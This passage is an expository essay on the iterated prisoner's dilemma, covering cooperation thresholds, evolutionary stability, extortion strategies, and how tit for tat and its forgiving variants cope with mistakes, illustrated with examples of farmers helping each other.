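The thresholds are easiest to see as gains and losses. When she defects for the first time, she gains T − R, which is 2 points. If she goes on defecting, she then gets 1 point instead of 3 in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is *w*/(1 − *w*), so cooperation is at least as good when 2*w*/(1 − *w*) is at least 2. That requires a *w* of at least 1/2. In letters, the condition is

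*w* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

If she alternates, she also gains 2 points in the first round. In the next round she cooperates while her partner defects, so she gets 0 instead of 3. After that she is back where she started. She therefore compares a certain gain of 2 with a loss of 3 that has probability *w*, and cooperation is at least as good when 3*w* is at least 2. That requires a *w* of at least 2/3, or in letters

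*w* ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

Tit for tat is a best reply to itself only if *w* meets both conditions, so with these payoffs *w* must be at least 2/3. At 0.6, cooperation earns 7.5 points, which is more than permanent defection earns (6.5) but less than alternating between defection and cooperation (7.8). A player who considered only permanent defection would therefore wrongly conclude that cooperation was safe. At 0.9, cooperation earns 30 points and clearly beats both alternatives.

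A *w* of 2/3 means the players can expect three rounds, counting the present one, so the relationship can be short. Other payoffs may require a much longer one. If T were 5.5 instead of 5, the second threshold would rise to 2.5/3, or about 0.83, and the players would need to expect six rounds. The usual requirement that R be greater than the average of T and S keeps the second threshold below 1.

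Grim trigger is a best reply to itself once *w* reaches 1/2, whereas tit for tat requires 2/3. Alternating between defection and cooperation gains nothing against a player who never forgives, so the only temptation is to defect permanently. When *w* is between 1/2 and 2/3, an unforgiving partner can therefore deter a self-interested player whom a forgiving one cannot, even if nobody ever makes a mistake.

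The same calculation covers impatience. If a farmer values next year's corn at only 80% of this year's, and the chance that she and her neighbour will both still be farming is 0.9, she will act as though *w* were 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, just above the 2/3 that tit for tat requires. If she then learns that she will probably have to sell the farm, her *w* may fall below 2/3, which would give her reason to stop cooperating. Her neighbours would therefore be wrong to rely on her record alone, since neither it nor her character would have changed.

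### Other stable arrangements

Like tit for tat, always defect can be a best reply to itself, and it is one however high *w* is. If a player's partner will defect whatever she does, she gets 0 instead of 1 each time she cooperates, and she cannot influence what he does next. Two people who each expect the other to always defect can therefore go on defecting forever.

The repeated game also has many equilibria between full cooperation and none. Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem because they all knew it before anyone published it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, any share of rounds spent in mutual cooperation, from none to all, can be the outcome of some Nash equilibrium. In the usual version, which concerns payoffs, players who are patient enough can average almost any combination of payoffs that the game allows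 in some equilibrium, provided that each averages more than the 1 point per round they could secure by defecting.

The proof uses a threat like that of grim trigger. The players follow some pattern of moves, and if either departs from it, the other defects for ever. The pattern can be unfair. Suppose that two farmers help each other for two seasons, and in every third season she helps him but he stays at home. Over the long run he averages about 3.7 points a season and she averages 2. If she refuses to help him in the third season, he will never help her again, and she will get 1 point a season from then on. With a *w* of 0.9, neither of them gains by breaking the pattern.

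The folk theorem shows that conditional cooperation can last among self-interested people, and the case for the proposal depends on this. But constant defection and regular exploitation can last too, so a society cannot justify a standard of conduct just by showing that it is stable. Mutual cooperation is preferable because it gives both players 3 points a round, while regular exploitation gives one of them less and constant defection gives both less.

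The theorem also makes the word "cooperator" harder to apply. In the farmers' unfair arrangement, one farmer defects once every three seasons, though the other has always cooperated with him. By the payoff table, he is therefore not a conditional cooperator. But if everyone in the village grew up with the arrangement, the neighbours may call him reliable because he does exactly what they expect. So a society has to decide what people owe each other before it can tell who is failing to cooperate.

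### Why tit for tat's threats are not always credible

A Nash equilibrium requires only that each strategy is a best reply to the other as the game actually unfolds. When two tit-for-tat players meet, neither ever defects, so neither has to carry out the threat to retaliate. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test in 1975. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the strategies would still be best replies to each other after any history of moves, including histories that never occur when both players follow their strategies. An equilibrium that relies on a threat a player would not want to carry out fails this test.

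Suppose that one of two tit-for-tat players defects once, and both then return to tit for tat. In the next round, the victim copies the defection, while the offender copies the victim's earlier cooperation. They then swap roles every round. Starting with the round in which she retaliates, the victim gets 5, then 0, then 5 again, and so on, for an expected total of 5/(1 − *w*²).

She could instead let the offence pass and cooperate. The offender is about to cooperate as well, so both would get 3 in every round from then on, and her total would be 3/(1 − *w*). With a *w* of 0.9, she gets 30 points by letting it pass and 26.3 by retaliating. These totals are the same as before because she faces the same choice as a player deciding whether to alternate against tit for tat, so if that player has no reason to defect first, she has no reason to retaliate.

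The victim is willing to retaliate only if *w* is at most 2/3, and a player is willing to cooperate in the first place only if *w* is at least 2/3, so both conditions hold only when *w* is exactly 2/3. Even then, tit for tat is not the best reply to itself after both players have just defected. If both follow it, they defect for ever and each gets a total of 1/(1 − *w*), which is 3 points. A player who instead cooperates from then on gets 0 in the first round and 3 in every later round, for a total of 3*w*/(1 − *w*), which is 6 points. So with these payoffs, tit for tat is not subgame perfect at any value of *w*.

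Grim trigger does pass the test once *w* reaches 1/2. After a defection, each player expects the other to defect for ever, and the best reply to that is to defect. The threat is therefore credible, since carrying it out is in each player's own interest. But one defection ends cooperation permanently, even if both players would like to start again.

This is a weakness in tit for tat as a model of self-interested people. An offender who thinks his victim cares only about her future points can expect her not to retaliate, and if she never would, he has no reason to cooperate. The problem is less serious if people retaliate out of anger or habit, or because they want others to know that they will. A farmer who refuses to help a neighbour who let him down may lose by it this year, but his threat to refuse is believable if everyone knows he is stubborn. Theorists have also designed strategies that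 respond as promptly as tit for tat but return to cooperation in a more orderly way, which matters most when people make mistakes.

### Spite and affection when the game is repeated

In a single play, a malicious player always defects, but she may behave differently if she expects to meet her partner again. Suppose she places a weight of −0.2 on his points, so that each point he gains bothers her as much as losing a fifth of a point herself. If both cooperate, each gets 3, which is worth 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 to her. If she defects while he cooperates, she gets 5 and he gets nothing, which is worth 5. If she cooperates while he defects, she gets nothing and he gets 5, which is worth −1.

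If she defects once against a tit-for-tat partner and then returns to cooperating, she gains 5 − 2.4 = 2.6 in the first round and loses 2.4 − (−1) = 3.4 in the next. She therefore cooperates if 3.4*w* is at least 2.6, which means *w* must be at least about 0.765. A *w* of about 0.62 is enough to rule out permanent defection. With a *w* of 0.9, cooperation is worth 24 to her, alternating between defection and cooperation is worth 21.6, and permanent defection is worth 12.2.

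A player with weight *a* cooperates with tit for tat when *w* is at least (2 − 3*a*)/(3 − 2*a*), as long as *a* is above −1 and low enough for her to be tempted to defect.

| Her weight on his payoff | Lowest *w* at which she cooperates with tit for tat |
|---|---|
| 0 (indifference) | 0.67 |
| −0.2 | 0.765 |
| −0.5 | 0.875 |
| −1 | None |

If a player gives her partner's payoff a weight of −1, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both worth zero to her, so her partner cannot reward her by cooperating. Any less spiteful player will cooperate if the future matters enough.

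So a person can bear others some ill will and still be a conditional cooperator, who counts as trustworthy under the proposal. A society that tested for malice might exclude her although she has never let anyone down. But her motive still affects when she cooperates. With a *w* of 0.7, she defects against a tit-for-tat neighbour with whom an indifferent person would cooperate. As a relationship nears its end, she also has reason to defect sooner than an indifferent person would. Her good record is evidence of how she behaves when she expects to need her neighbours, so they should be more careful with her once she no longer does.

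Altruism can also make long-run cooperation harder, as Bernheim and Stark showed in 1988. *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* (Alger and Weibull, 2017) studies pairs of equally altruistic players who use grim trigger. Because an altruistic player minds harming the other, she is less tempted to defect, but she can also be less willing to punish. Alger and Weibull mention a loving parent who cannot credibly threaten a child with even a mild punishment, an idea they trace to Bernheim and Stark.

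One of their examples uses payoffs of 10, 6, 2 and 0, double those used here, which leaves the thresholds unchanged. If each player gives the other's points a weight of at least 2/3, they cooperate even in a single play, without threats. If the weight is at most 1/4, they can punish each other, and a little altruism makes cooperation easier to sustain. At a weight of 0.2, grim trigger sustains cooperation from a *w* of about 0.37 instead of 0.5. But between 1/4 and 2/3, grim trigger cannot sustain cooperation at any *w*.

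In a single play, players in this middle range defect on cooperators and cooperate with defectors. Suppose two players each give the other's points a weight of 1/2. Defecting on a cooperator is worth 5 to each of them, while mutual cooperation is worth 4.5, so each is tempted to defect. If one does, the other is supposed to defect for ever. But mutual defection is worth only 1.5 to her, while cooperating with a defector is worth 2.5, because she counts half of his 5 points. She would rather go on being exploited than punish him, and he knows this, so her threat does not deter him.

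Alger and Weibull also give an example where altruism does no such harm. With payoffs of 10, 8, 4 and 0, a player loses more by cooperating with a defector, so players remain willing to punish until they are so altruistic that they no longer need to. The harm altruism does therefore depends on the payoffs. It may also depend on the strategy, since Alger and Weibull considered only grim trigger.

Goodwill is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthiness, even though most people would rather live among the mildly affectionate than the mildly spiteful. A spiteful neighbour may return every favour because she knows others will retaliate if she doesn't, while two friends who would forgive each other anything may each let the other down. This gives a society a further reason to look at what people do.

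### How people play repeated games

Real players are rarely sure of their partner's strategy and do not calculate thresholds, but the payoffs still affect how much they cooperate. Rapoport and colleagues recall a 1965 experiment in which Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah compared seven versions of the game. The share of cooperative moves ranged from 26.8% to 77.4%.

People cooperated least in a version where T was 50, R was 1, P was −1 and S was −50. A player gains 49 points by defecting on a cooperator, while mutual cooperation is worth only 2 points a round more than mutual defection. Both thresholds for tit for tat are 49/51, or about 0.96, so players would need to expect more than 25 rounds before cooperation became a best reply, and it is unsurprising that few cooperated.

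In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), the economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette tested more directly how the prospect of future rounds affects cooperation. Students played many repeated games, changing partners between games. After each round, a computer continued the game with a probability of either 1/2 or 3/4, and the reward for mutual cooperation also varied. Students cooperated more when the game was more likely to continue and when the reward was larger. As they gained experience, cooperation became common in some games, but not in all those where it was an equilibrium.

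Dal Bó and Fréchette reached a similar conclusion in their 2018 survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, for which they pooled data from many experiments. People are more likely to cooperate when cooperation can be an equilibrium, but often most of them still do not. Cooperation rates are high only when cooperating is a good choice even for someone very unsure what her partner will do.

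The earlier calculation can also account for a player's uncertainty about her partner's strategy. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and she thinks that he either plays tit for tat or always defects, and must choose between the same two strategies herself. If he plays tit for tat, she does better by playing it too, as long as *w* is above 1/2. If he always defects, she scores 1 point less with tit for tat, because she cooperates in the first round and gets nothing. Tit for tat is therefore the better choice if the probability that he plays it is at least (1 − *w*)/(3*w* − 1).

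At a *w* of 0.6, this probability is 50%, so she should cooperate only if she thinks her partner is at least as likely to play tit for tat as to defect. At 0.75 it is 20%, and at 0.9 it is about 6%. When the players are likely to meet many more times, being exploited once is a small loss compared with the chance of a long relationship that benefits her. But even someone willing to return cooperation has reason to defect first if they may meet only once or twice more and she thinks her partner is unlikely to cooperate.

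A society can therefore encourage cooperation without changing anyone's motives, by making people more likely to meet again or by giving them more reason to expect others to cooperate.

Dal Bó and Fréchette found that three simple strategies account for most of what happens in these experiments: always defect, tit for tat and grim trigger. In most experiments, researchers have to infer a player's strategy from her moves, which is difficult when nobody defects. So *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019) asked people to design strategies that would play in their place. Writing the strategies down hardly changed how people behaved. Tit for tat and grim trigger were again among the common choices, and the strategies people used to support cooperation changed with the payoffs and the continuation probability.

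Conditional cooperators therefore exist outside game theory and are not rare. But many people in these experiments always defected, and some pairs failed to settle into cooperation even over the long run. A player who always defects may be greedy, or she may have wrongly expected her partners to defect. If she never cooperates, she may never find out that some of them would have cooperated in return.

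## Stability in a population: what can displace tit for tat

Two people who are likely to keep meeting have good reason to go on playing tit for tat with each other. In a society of many people, though, members may switch strategies when they see others doing better. For conditional cooperation to last there, a few people must be able to start it among defectors, and it must survive newcomers who behave differently.

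Evolutionary game theory models a population whose members meet in pairs and play the repeated game. Strategies become more common if they score above average and rarer if they score below it. In the usual model, a strategy's share of the population is multiplied by its score divided by the average score. If 20% of people play a strategy that earns 30 points when the average is 25, then 24% will play it in the next generation. Biologists think of the extra players as offspring, but in a human society they are more likely to be people who have copied a successful neighbour.

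With a *w* of 0.9, a pair can expect to play ten rounds, and the three simplest strategies score as follows:

| Player's strategy | Against tit for tat | Against always cooperate | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| **Always cooperate** | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| **Always defect** | 14 | 50 | 10 |

### How a few reciprocators get in

Suppose everyone in a village always defects, so each villager earns 10 points from every partner. A lone newcomer who plays tit for tat earns only 9 from each, so nobody has a reason to copy her.

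A small group of newcomers can succeed if they meet each other more often than they would by chance, as relatives or neighbours do. Let *p* be the fraction of their meetings that they have with each other. They average 30*p* + 9(1 − *p*) points, while the defectors, who hardly ever meet them, still average about 10. The newcomers therefore do better when *p* is above 1/21, or about 5%. Axelrod and Hamilton used clusters like this to explain how cooperation could begin where nobody cooperates.

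For other values of *w*, the fraction must be above (1 − *w*)/(3 − *w*). That is about 14% when *w* is 2/3 and only 0.5% when *w* is 0.99.

If everyone meets at random, the reciprocators overtake the defectors only once they make up 1/17 of the population, or about 6%, which is 59 people in a village of 1,000. With clustering, a household of five could start displacing the defectors if one in twenty of their dealings were with each other.

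Defectors cannot invade a village that plays tit for tat by arriving in a cluster. They score 10 with each other and 14 with the villagers, who score 30 among themselves, so they do worse however often they meet each other. Unconditional cooperators can invade a village of defectors in a cluster, but they score nothing against the defectors, so more than a third of their meetings must be with each other. As they spread, they would also raise the scores of the defectors, who get 50 points from each cooperator they meet.

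### The dispute over evolutionary stability

Axelrod and Hamilton argued in 1981 that tit for tat is evolutionarily stable if *w* is high enough. In 1987, Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum published a proof that no pure strategy, meaning one that leaves no move to chance, is evolutionarily stable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the two claims are compatible because they rely on different definitions of stability.

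Axelrod and Hamilton showed that no newcomer could score more against tit-for-tat players than those players score against each other. This is the same best-reply test that applies to two players, so it gives the same thresholds for *w*. The biologist John Maynard Smith, who introduced the idea of evolutionary stability with George Price, set a stricter condition. A newcomer must score less against the natives than the natives score against each other or, if those scores are equal, the natives must score more against the newcomer than newcomers score against each other. A small group of newcomers then dies out.

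Tit for tat passes this test against always defect, because a newcomer who always defects scores 14 against a native, while natives score 30 with each other. It fails against always cooperate, because natives and newcomers all cooperate in every round and score 30 whoever they meet, so nothing removes the newcomers.

Every strategy in the repeated game has this problem. Whatever the natives do, some other strategy, called a neutral mutant, makes the same moves against them and against itself, and plays differently only against a third kind of player. Because a neutral mutant always exists, no strategy can satisfy Maynard Smith's definition if every possible strategy may enter.

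Newcomers of different kinds can give each other an advantage. Suppose a few people in a tit-for-tat village play tit for two tats, defecting only after two defections in a row. A few others are suspicious, and defect in the first round before playing tit for tat. When a tit-for-tat player meets a suspicious one, they take turns defecting, and the tit-for-tat player expects 23.7 points. A tit-for-two-tats player overlooks the first defection, the two then cooperate, and she expects 27. Both expect 30 with everyone else, so tit for two tats does better than tit for tat as long as some suspicious players remain.

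### How unconditional cooperation lets defectors in

When two strategies do equally well, which one becomes more common depends on chance, a process called drift. In a village where everyone cooperates, a child may learn from her aunt to help everyone, or from her uncle to help everyone except people who have let her down. She will do equally well with either rule, so after some generations the village may contain many unconditional cooperators.

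A defector who then arrives earns 50 points from each unconditional cooperator and 14 from each tit-for-tat player, while the villagers still earn about 30. If *x* is the share of unconditional cooperators, he does better than the villagers when 50*x* + 14(1 − *x*) > 30, or when *x* is above 4/9 (about 44%). In a village where 60% cooperate unconditionally, he averages 35.6. People start to copy him, although defection would have failed in the same village a few generations earlier.

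As defectors spread, the unconditional cooperators suffer most, since they get nothing from a defector while a tit-for-tat player gets 9. The defectors gradually eliminate the players they exploit. If enough tit-for-tat players are left when the unconditional cooperators have gone, they can displace the defectors. They need to be more than about 6% of the population if players meet at random, but can be fewer if they cluster.

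Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund saw a similar reversal in 1992, in computer simulations of strategies whose responses to the other player's last move were partly random. Most simulations ended in constant defection. But when the starting mixture included a strategy very close to tit for tat, a few reciprocators survived the rise of the exploiters and came back once the exploiters had run out of victims. A more forgiving strategy then replaced the reciprocators.

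### How large an invasion tit for tat can withstand

In *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation*, Bendor and Swistak (1997) examined how much of Axelrod's account holds up against these objections. They concluded that part of it is false, but that strategies that cooperate conditionally and retaliate have an advantage in one specific sense.

Bendor and Swistak's answer depends on the difference between strong and weak stability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that natives with a strongly stable strategy eradicate an invasion, while natives with a weakly stable one survive it. Maynard Smith's test is for strong stability. Bendor and Swistak relax it for weak stability, so that when a newcomer ties with the natives, the natives need only do at least as well against the newcomer as newcomers do against each other. They also assume that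 strategies grow in proportion to their scores.

Tit for tat is weakly stable when *w* is above 2/3. A newcomer can tie with the natives only by cooperating with them in every round, so the natives get 30 from him. Two newcomers with the same pure strategy always make the same move as each other, so they each get 3 or 1 in each round and can't expect more than 30 in total. The natives therefore do at least as well against newcomers as newcomers do against each other.

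But weak stability does little to distinguish strategies, because always defect is weakly stable too, and when the future matters enough, there are weakly stable strategies for any level of cooperation from none to all. Bendor and Swistak therefore asked how common a strategy has to be to resist every possible group of newcomers, a threshold they call its minimal stabilizing frequency. The lower the threshold, the larger the invasion the strategy can withstand.

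No strategy can resist every possible rival with less than half the population. A rival group could recognise its own members by an opening sequence of moves, cooperate with them and defect on everyone else. In a very long game, the opening moves hardly affect average scores. Tit-for-tat players and members of the rival group each average 3 points a round within their own group and 1 with the other group, so whichever group is larger does better.

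Bendor and Swistak proved that nice, retaliatory strategies come as close to this limit as any strategy can. A retaliatory strategy always defects immediately after the other player defects. As *w* approaches 1, the share of the population that such strategies need to resist invasion approaches one half, so a group of tit-for-tat players can withstand an invasion of almost its own size. Always defect is the least robust strategy. At a *w* of 0.9, defectors need about 94% of the population to hold off tit-for-tat players whom they meet at random, and at 0.99 they need 99.5%.

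For shorter relationships, tit for tat needs somewhat more than half of the population. Against a defector that exploits unconditional cooperators, the minimum is 1/(2*w*), or about 56% when *w* is 0.9. Against a club whose members identify themselves by defecting once, it is 54%.

This result shows that conditional cooperators have an advantage over defectors, but they are still vulnerable to drift. A village could absorb one small group of harmless newcomers after another until fewer than half the villagers still retaliated. Defectors who could not have entered at the beginning could then do so. Bendor and Swistak's proof also assumes that nobody makes mistakes.

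### Partners and rivals

Tit for tat is one of many strategies that make cooperation the best reply. Christian Hilbe, Krishnendu Chatterjee and Martin Nowak described a wider class in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (2018). Their definitions use each player's average score per round over a very long game.

A player has a *partner* strategy if she never defects first and if the other player, however he plays, averages less than R whenever she does. With the usual payoffs, R is 3 points a round, so he cannot push her average below 3 without his own falling below 3 too. A player has a *rival* strategy if she averages at least as much as the other player, however he plays.

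Nobody can average more than 3 points a round against a partner. Two players together can average at most 6, so if the other player got more than 3, the partner would get less than 3. By the definition of a partner, the other player would then also get less than 3, which is a contradiction. The other player therefore does best by cooperating. Akin (2013) calls strategies with these properties "good" and shows that two players who use them are in a Nash equilibrium in which each gets the full reward for cooperation.

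| Strategy | Partner? | Rival? |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | No | No |
| Always defect | No | Yes |
| Tit for tat | Yes | Yes |
| Grim trigger | Yes | Yes |
| Tit for tat, but forgiving one defection in ten | Yes | No |

Tit for tat counts as a rival strategy because its player can fall behind by only one round's losses, which make no difference to the average in a long game. The forgiving version does fall behind on average, scoring 0.9 per round against 1.4 for an opponent who always defects. It is still a partner strategy, because that opponent would get 3 per round by cooperating.

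A partner is the closest thing in the theory to a trustworthy person. Someone who cooperates with her can count on 3 points a round, and can lose them only by defecting himself. The definition also does not depend on her motives. She may be fond of him, or she may have worked out that this is the best way to earn 3 points.

The unconditional cooperator would never let anyone down, but she fails the definition because another player can get 5 points a round from her while she gets nothing. This is odd if partners are meant to be the trustworthy ones. The definition combines two qualities that people usually keep apart, treating others well and being hard to exploit. A neighbour deciding whether to lend her a ladder needs her only to treat others well, but lasting cooperation in a society also requires enough people who are hard to exploit.

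### Extortion

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered "zero-determinant" strategies, which seemed to undermine the case for cooperation. A player who uses one can enforce a linear relationship between her long-run score and her opponent's, whatever he does (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013, *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*). An extortioner sets this relationship so that she takes the larger share of any gain from cooperating.

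Suppose she makes sure that her gain above 1 point a round, which both would get from mutual defection, is always twice his. She can do this with the following rule:

- After both have cooperated, she cooperates with a probability of 7/9.
- After she has defected and he has cooperated, she cooperates with a probability of 2/3.
- After he has defected, she defects.

If he always defects, both average 1 point per round. If he always cooperates, she ends up cooperating in three quarters of the rounds. He gets 3 points in those rounds and nothing in the others, for an average of 2.25, while she averages 3.5. Compared with mutual defection, she gains 2.5 points per round, twice his gain of 1.25. He cannot do better with any other strategy, because she gains two points for every point he gains, and the payoffs do not allow both averages to rise further in that ratio.

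An opponent who cares only about his own score should therefore give in, though he would get 3 points a round with a partner. If he plays tit for tat instead, the two eventually fall into constant defection and average 1 point each. This stops the extortioner from profiting, but the tit for tat player scores 1.25 points a round less than he would by giving in.

In a large population, extortioners also play each other. Each tries to get twice as far above 1 point as the other, which is possible only if both get exactly 1. If everyone else were an extortioner, a person who always cooperated would average 2.25 while the rest averaged 1, so others would have reason to copy her. In a population of two, the extortioner never meets another extortioner, and anyone who compared the extortioner's 3.5 points with the cooperator's 2.25 would copy the extortioner.

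Extortioners can still spread among unconditional cooperators, because an extortioner gets 3.5 points a round from a cooperator, while cooperators get only 3 from each other. As extortioners become more common, they meet each other more often, and they stop spreading when they reach 2/7 of the population, or about 29%. Tit for tat can keep them out if at least one person in five plays it and the rest always cooperate, because a new extortioner then gets no more than the 3 points a round that everyone else gets.

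Retaliators do worse if extortioners are already established. In a population with 2/7 extortioners and 5/7 unconditional cooperators, a tit for tat player averages 2.43, compared with 2.79 for those who give in. So one person may not gain by resisting extortion, even though extortion would not be worthwhile if enough people resisted it.

Stewart and Plotkin found that extortion does not succeed in evolving populations, but related strategies that are generous can. Yandell, in *A Twist in Evolutionary Game Theory*, reported on a separate analysis in *Nature Communications*, in which a selfish strategy also failed as the population around it evolved.

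### Does evolution reach full cooperation?

Even if cooperation can resist defectors, it may take a long time to appear or may keep breaking down. Simulation results have varied with which strategies are allowed and how new ones enter. In the early 1990s, Bruce Linster ran tournaments with 26 simple deterministic strategies. Grim trigger usually grew to more than half of the population, but other strategies, including tit for tat and always cooperate, survived alongside it. Under a few conditions, the mix of strategies cycled.

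Many studies have found that cooperation evolves reliably only when cooperators give up little compared with the benefit they provide. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) argues that this is partly because those studies used small populations in which new strategies rarely appeared. In his model, members of a population play very long games with randomly chosen partners. Each member then usually compares scores with another and tends to copy the other's strategy if it scored higher, but sometimes adopts a random new strategy instead.

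With 100 members and a new strategy in one of every 10,000 updates, payoffs stayed low in many prisoner's dilemmas. With 1,000 members and a new strategy in one of every 100 updates, the population reached the highest possible payoff in every prisoner's dilemma he tried, even when players remembered only the previous round. When two players earn the most together by cooperating every round, as they do with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this means nearly complete cooperation.

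Nowak looked more closely at games in which a player can give up some of its own payoff to give the other a larger benefit. When the player gave up 95% as much as the other gained, populations switched between cooperation and defection. A population of 1,000 with strong selection spent nearly all its time cooperating if between 0.5% and 5% of updates introduced a random strategy. If fewer than 0.01% did, it spent more time in defection than in cooperation. If more than 5% did, new strategies arrived faster than selection could sort them, and the population hovered between cooperation and defection.

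New strategies shorten the periods of defection, which last until strategies like tit for tat appear and form a cluster. In large populations, new strategies can also make cooperation last longer. Nowak found that cooperation typically ends because reciprocators drift into being too lenient, as in the village where unconditional cooperators slowly replaced tit-for-tat players. A large population with a steady supply of new strategies contains many kinds of reciprocator at once, which slows the drift. In populations of 100, however, cooperation broke down sooner when new strategies appeared more often.

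Cooperation was high in populations of 1,000 or 10,000, even when the cost of cooperating was 99.7% of the benefit. But this result depends on how new strategies arise. Nowak's random strategies were weighted towards near-certain responses, such as almost always cooperating after the other player has cooperated. When he drew them evenly from all the possibilities, the populations reached the highest payoff in few of the games. He also assumed that players rarely make mistakes. And a village of 100 people is closer in size to his small populations, where cooperation often failed, than to his large ones.

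### Why a society needs people who retaliate

Conditional cooperators can enter a society of defectors in small numbers and, once common, can hold off large invasions. But when everyone around them cooperates, they have no self-interested reason to remain conditional. The proposal's premise that conditional cooperation can sustain itself therefore needs qualifying.

A few defectors help to keep a population playing tit for tat. A tit-for-tat player earns 9 points more than an unconditional cooperator whenever she meets a defector. If 1% of the population defects, this is worth an average of 0.09 points per partner, on a total of about 30. Chance may easily outweigh such a small advantage. The better a society keeps defectors out, the smaller the advantage becomes, and with no defectors it disappears.

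A society of indiscriminate cooperators is therefore vulnerable to defectors. Its members earn 30 points from each other, but the first defector to arrive earns 50 from each of them. This supports the proposal's recommendation that society guard against people who do not cooperate.

A group can guard against defectors collectively instead of relying only on private retaliation. A club, for example, can audit its treasurer every year, even if no treasurer has stolen anything for decades. The members then stay protected without each having to be suspicious.

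It is harder to decide how to treat someone who cooperates with everybody, including known cheats. She is trustworthy in her own dealings, but she helps people who will go on to exploit her neighbours. A tit-for-tat player cannot respond to this, because he looks only at how she has treated him, and she has always treated him well. To tell her apart from another tit-for-tat player, he would have to look at how she treats other people.

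Bendor and Swistak (2001), in *The Evolution of Norms*, use a stricter standard than the weak stability of their earlier work. They prove that no strategy can meet this standard unless it includes sanctions by third parties, who punish someone for what he did to another member of the group. They call rules with such sanctions social norms. Some stable norms leave everyone worse off than they could be, because third parties can enforce a harmful custom as well as a useful one. But Bendor and Swistak show that efficient norms are more stable than inefficient ones, so groups tend to drift towards better rules in the long run.

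## Mistakes, forgiveness and intention

The calculations so far assume that players always make the move they intend and correctly see what the other player did. Real people forget appointments, fall ill and misread each other. Game theorists call such mistakes noise. A farmer makes a mistake of action if she sets out to help her neighbour and her cart breaks down on the way. Her neighbour makes a mistake of perception if she helps in a field he can't see and he thinks she stayed at home.

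Noise causes two problems for the proposal to judge people by whether they cooperate. It can ruin cooperation between people who both want it, and it puts defections on the records of people who meant to cooperate.

### What one mistake does to tit for tat

Suppose Ruth and Tom are farmers who both play tit for tat. They help each other until Ruth's cart breaks down in the second season.

| Season | Ruth | Tom | Points (Ruth, Tom) |
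|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |

The two take turns defecting each season, just as they would after a deliberate defection, and each averages 2.5 points instead of 3. Neither wants to exploit the other, but each keeps copying the other's last move.

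Only another mistake can end this turn-taking, and it may make things worse. Suppose it is Ruth's turn to cooperate and Tom's to defect. If Tom helps by mistake, both go back to steady cooperation. If Ruth stays at home by mistake, both keep defecting until another mistake starts the turn-taking again.

If both players make mistakes at the same steady rate, they spend half of a very long game taking turns, a quarter in mutual cooperation and a quarter in mutual defection. This is because any mistake during mutual cooperation or mutual defection leads to turn-taking, while a mistake during turn-taking is equally likely to lead to either of the other two. Each player then averages ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25 points a round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two players who chose their moves at random would do just as well. Rarer mistakes make each phase last longer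 but don't change the share of time spent in each.

Shorter relationships suffer less from mistakes, because they may end before either player makes one. If each player makes a mistake in 1% of rounds and *w* is 0.9, two tit-for-tat players can expect about 29 points, compared with 30 without mistakes. With a *w* of 0.99, they can expect 253 instead of 300. Grim trigger is more fragile, because a single mistake ends cooperation for good. At the same error rate, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average.

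### Forgiving at random

The simplest remedy is to forgive some defections. A player of generous tit for tat always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and also after a fraction of defections, chosen at random. If Tom forgives Ruth's missed harvest, the feud never starts, and if he retaliates, Ruth may still end it by forgiving him.

Too much forgiveness would invite exploitation. Suppose Tom forgives with probability *q*, and Ruth considers defecting once in a very long game and then cooperating again. She gains T − R, or 2 points, straight away. In the next round Tom punishes her with probability 1 − *q*, which costs her R − S, or 3 points. She has no reason to defect as long as 3(1 − *q*) is at least 2, so *q* can be at most 1/3. If she defected in every round instead, she would average 1 + 4*q* points, which is no more than 3 as long as *q* is at most 1/2. Tom has to deter both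 plans, so the most he can forgive is the smaller of the two limits:

*q* = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)} = min{1/3, 1/2} = 1/3.

The political scientist Per Molander published this formula in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces it but gives 25% for these payoffs, which seems to be a mistake.

At a forgiveness rate of 1/3, a mistake leads to two retaliatory defections on average before a player forgives one. With mistakes in 1% of moves, two generous players average about 2.97 points a round over a long game, compared with 2.25 for two tit-for-tat players. Against someone who always defects, however, a generous player averages only 2/3 of a point a round, while a tit-for-tat player gets 1.

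The limit is lower when the relationship may end soon, because the punishment may never come. Ruth then compares a certain gain of 2 with an expected loss of 3*w*(1 − *q*), so Tom can forgive at most 1 − 2/(3*w*) of her defections. This limit is 26% when *w* is 0.9, 11% when it is 0.75, and zero when it is 2/3, the lowest *w* at which tit for tat is a best reply to itself.

### Accepting punishment

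Under contrite tit for tat, the offender repairs the damage, whereas generosity leaves the repair to the victim. Each player tracks who is in good standing. A player loses good standing by defecting on someone who has it, and gets it back by cooperating. A contrite player defects only when she is in good standing and the other player is not.

If Ruth and Tom both play this way, her missed harvest puts her in bad standing. The next season Tom stays at home without losing his own standing, and Ruth helps him anyway. Her help restores her standing, and both cooperate from then on. Over the two seasons each gets 5 points instead of 6.

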